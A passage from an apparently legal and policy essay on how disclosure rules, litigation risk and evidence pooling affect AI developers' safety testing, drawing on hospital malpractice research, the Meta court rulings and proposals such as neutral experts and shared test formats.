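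Computer security researchers have argued about this problem for much longer. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall and colleagues explain that hiding a design can make an attack harder. Relying on secrecy is dangerous, though, because somebody else may find a flaw even if nobody publishes it.

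The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. A researcher tells the developer about a flaw privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes, which lets other developers avoid the same mistake. Many companies also run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

This is a better model for AI safety tests than permanent secrecy, but it assumes that the developer can fix the flaw. A developer may block one attack prompt and leave dozens of variations that still work, and the same prompt may work on a competitor's model. The developer also can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A sensible rule would be to publish failure rates promptly and withhold working attacks for longer, but only until a set deadline.

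### Do lawsuits discourage testing?

Companies may respond to the threat of disclosure by testing less or writing less down. Taylor (1993) made this argument about product safety. He explained that to win punitive damages, a plaintiff must prove that the manufacturer knew its product was harmful, so a company can reduce its risk by not testing. He proposed a privilege that would let companies withhold safety test data from plaintiffs who seek such damages.

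Product liability law provides a partial answer. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that it treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. A developer that ran no tests could still lose an ordinary injury claim, but it might avoid punitive damages, so Taylor's incentive doesn't disappear.

#### Evidence from hospitals

The best research on this question is about hospitals. The Institute of Medicine's influential 1999 report *To Err Is Human* said that the threat of malpractice suits discourages people from disclosing errors. Hyman and Silver's *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* (2005) reviewed the research and found no rigorous evidence for this. Doctors' error reporting had little to do with their risk of being sued. Hyman and Silver put more blame on a medical culture that shames people for mistakes, and on payment systems that don't reward safety.

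Schwartz (2013), in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, surveyed people who manage legal risk and patient safety in hospitals, and interviewed 35 of them. Many said that hospitals used to tell staff to keep quiet after an error but now encourage them to discuss it. When the University of Michigan's health system started admitting errors and offering compensation, claims fell from 136 in 1999 to 61 in 2006.

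The survey has serious limitations. Only 413 of more than 5,000 people responded, large hospitals were overrepresented, and risk managers may have an overly favorable view of their own hospitals. More importantly, Schwartz's participants attributed the new openness partly to legal protection for internal discussions of errors. Her study is good evidence that candor can coexist with lawsuits, but not that it would survive if claimants could read everything.

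#### Evidence from companies

Evidence from companies is less reassuring. Billings et al. (2021), in *Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?*, cite research suggesting that managers disclose less after a lawsuit over their earnings statements. But this research concerns public announcements, and managers could say less to investors while testing as much as before. Cyber insurance offers a closer parallel to the worry about AI. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies and insurers in that field sometimes turn to lawyers instead of safety engineers and bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

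Meta is the most relevant example. The D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) discusses four internal documents from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. A third describes lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research because of the risk from lawsuits.

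Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used this advice to obscure its liability, and ordered it to hand over the documents despite attorney-client privilege. She did not decide whether Meta had done so. Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and upheld the privilege. The federal court found no evidence that Meta had destroyed anything, because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. In a brief supporting Meta, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice (2026) argued that lawyers routinely tell employees to be careful about what they write, and cited a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*.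 In July the D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's ruling stand because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

Whichever court was right about privilege, the documents are strong evidence that fear of lawsuits can affect safety research. When research has been edited, courts can partly address the problem by ordering companies to produce earlier drafts. A federal magistrate judge took a similar approach in June 2026, protecting lawyers' messages about a Meta slide deck but ordering the company to produce more versions of the deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Such orders don't help when lawyers have persuaded researchers not to do a study at all.

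The concern that disclosure discourages safety testing is a strong objection to discovery in general, but a weaker one to pooling. Even a strict protective order lets the opposing lawyers read the research, and they are the people a worried company most wants to keep it from. Sharing it with a second family's lawyers increases the possible harm to the company and could discourage some additional testing, but most of the effect probably comes from the first lawsuit.

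One compromise would be to copy part of the hospitals' approach. The law could protect employees' candid discussions after an incident but require the company to disclose test results and basic facts. That would work best if the company also had a legal duty to test.

### Narrower protection

Courts could allow more pooling of evidence and still protect secrets in several ways. Less secrecy also need not prevent settlements. Engstrom et al. (2025) found that harassment cases in Los Angeles still settled after California restricted secrecy.

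Redaction, the simplest protection, works well for names and weapons instructions, as in the Tumbler Ridge order, but it can make raw results impossible to merge. If two developers black out their prompts, a researcher can't tell whether they ran the same test. The developers could instead replace each prompt with a short description, such as "user describes suicide as part of a story".

A secure reading room lets approved experts read unredacted files without taking copies. OpenAI's source code computer works this way in one case. To compare developers, the same experts would need permission to read several companies' files and use what they learned from one to interpret another. Today's protective orders usually forbid that. Reading rooms suit documents better than data. A researcher can't analyze thousands of conversations just by taking notes, so the room would need its own computers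 and software.

A neutral expert could solve more of the problem. Federal judges can already appoint their own experts, although they rarely do. Each developer would give the expert its complete test results. The expert would check that the results were comparable and report only totals, so competitors would never see one another's prompts or users' conversations.

Totals can still reveal a company's confidential results if too few companies take part. Suppose OpenAI has two failures in 500 trials, and the expert reports five failures in 1,000 trials for OpenAI and Anthropic together. OpenAI can work out that Anthropic had three. With at least three developers, none could do this alone, though in a group of three, two could work out the third's results by sharing their numbers.

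Totals also don't show which developer's chatbot is the most dangerous, and a parent would probably want to know that more than the industry average. The expert could tell regulators each company's results and publish the name of any company above an agreed failure rate. A developer that expected to be named would probably refuse to take part, so this would need a court order or a law. If the developers were defendants in different courts, several judges would also have to cooperate.

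Shared test formats would make evidence on safety testing easier to combine, and developers could adopt them without a court order. For each trial, a developer could record the exact model version, its hidden instructions, the type of prompt, the reply, and the rule used to grade it. Strauss and colleagues think that existing tools for monitoring language models make standardized access for researchers increasingly feasible, but that developers would need some protection from liability before agreeing to it.

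The same format would let outsiders add their own tests of public models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safe harbors for this work, which would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they test in good faith, report flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise most of these protections in their terms of use now. Researchers can publish outside tests without anyone's permission, and a judge could compare the results with the company's own. However, these tests can't show what the company knew before a launch.
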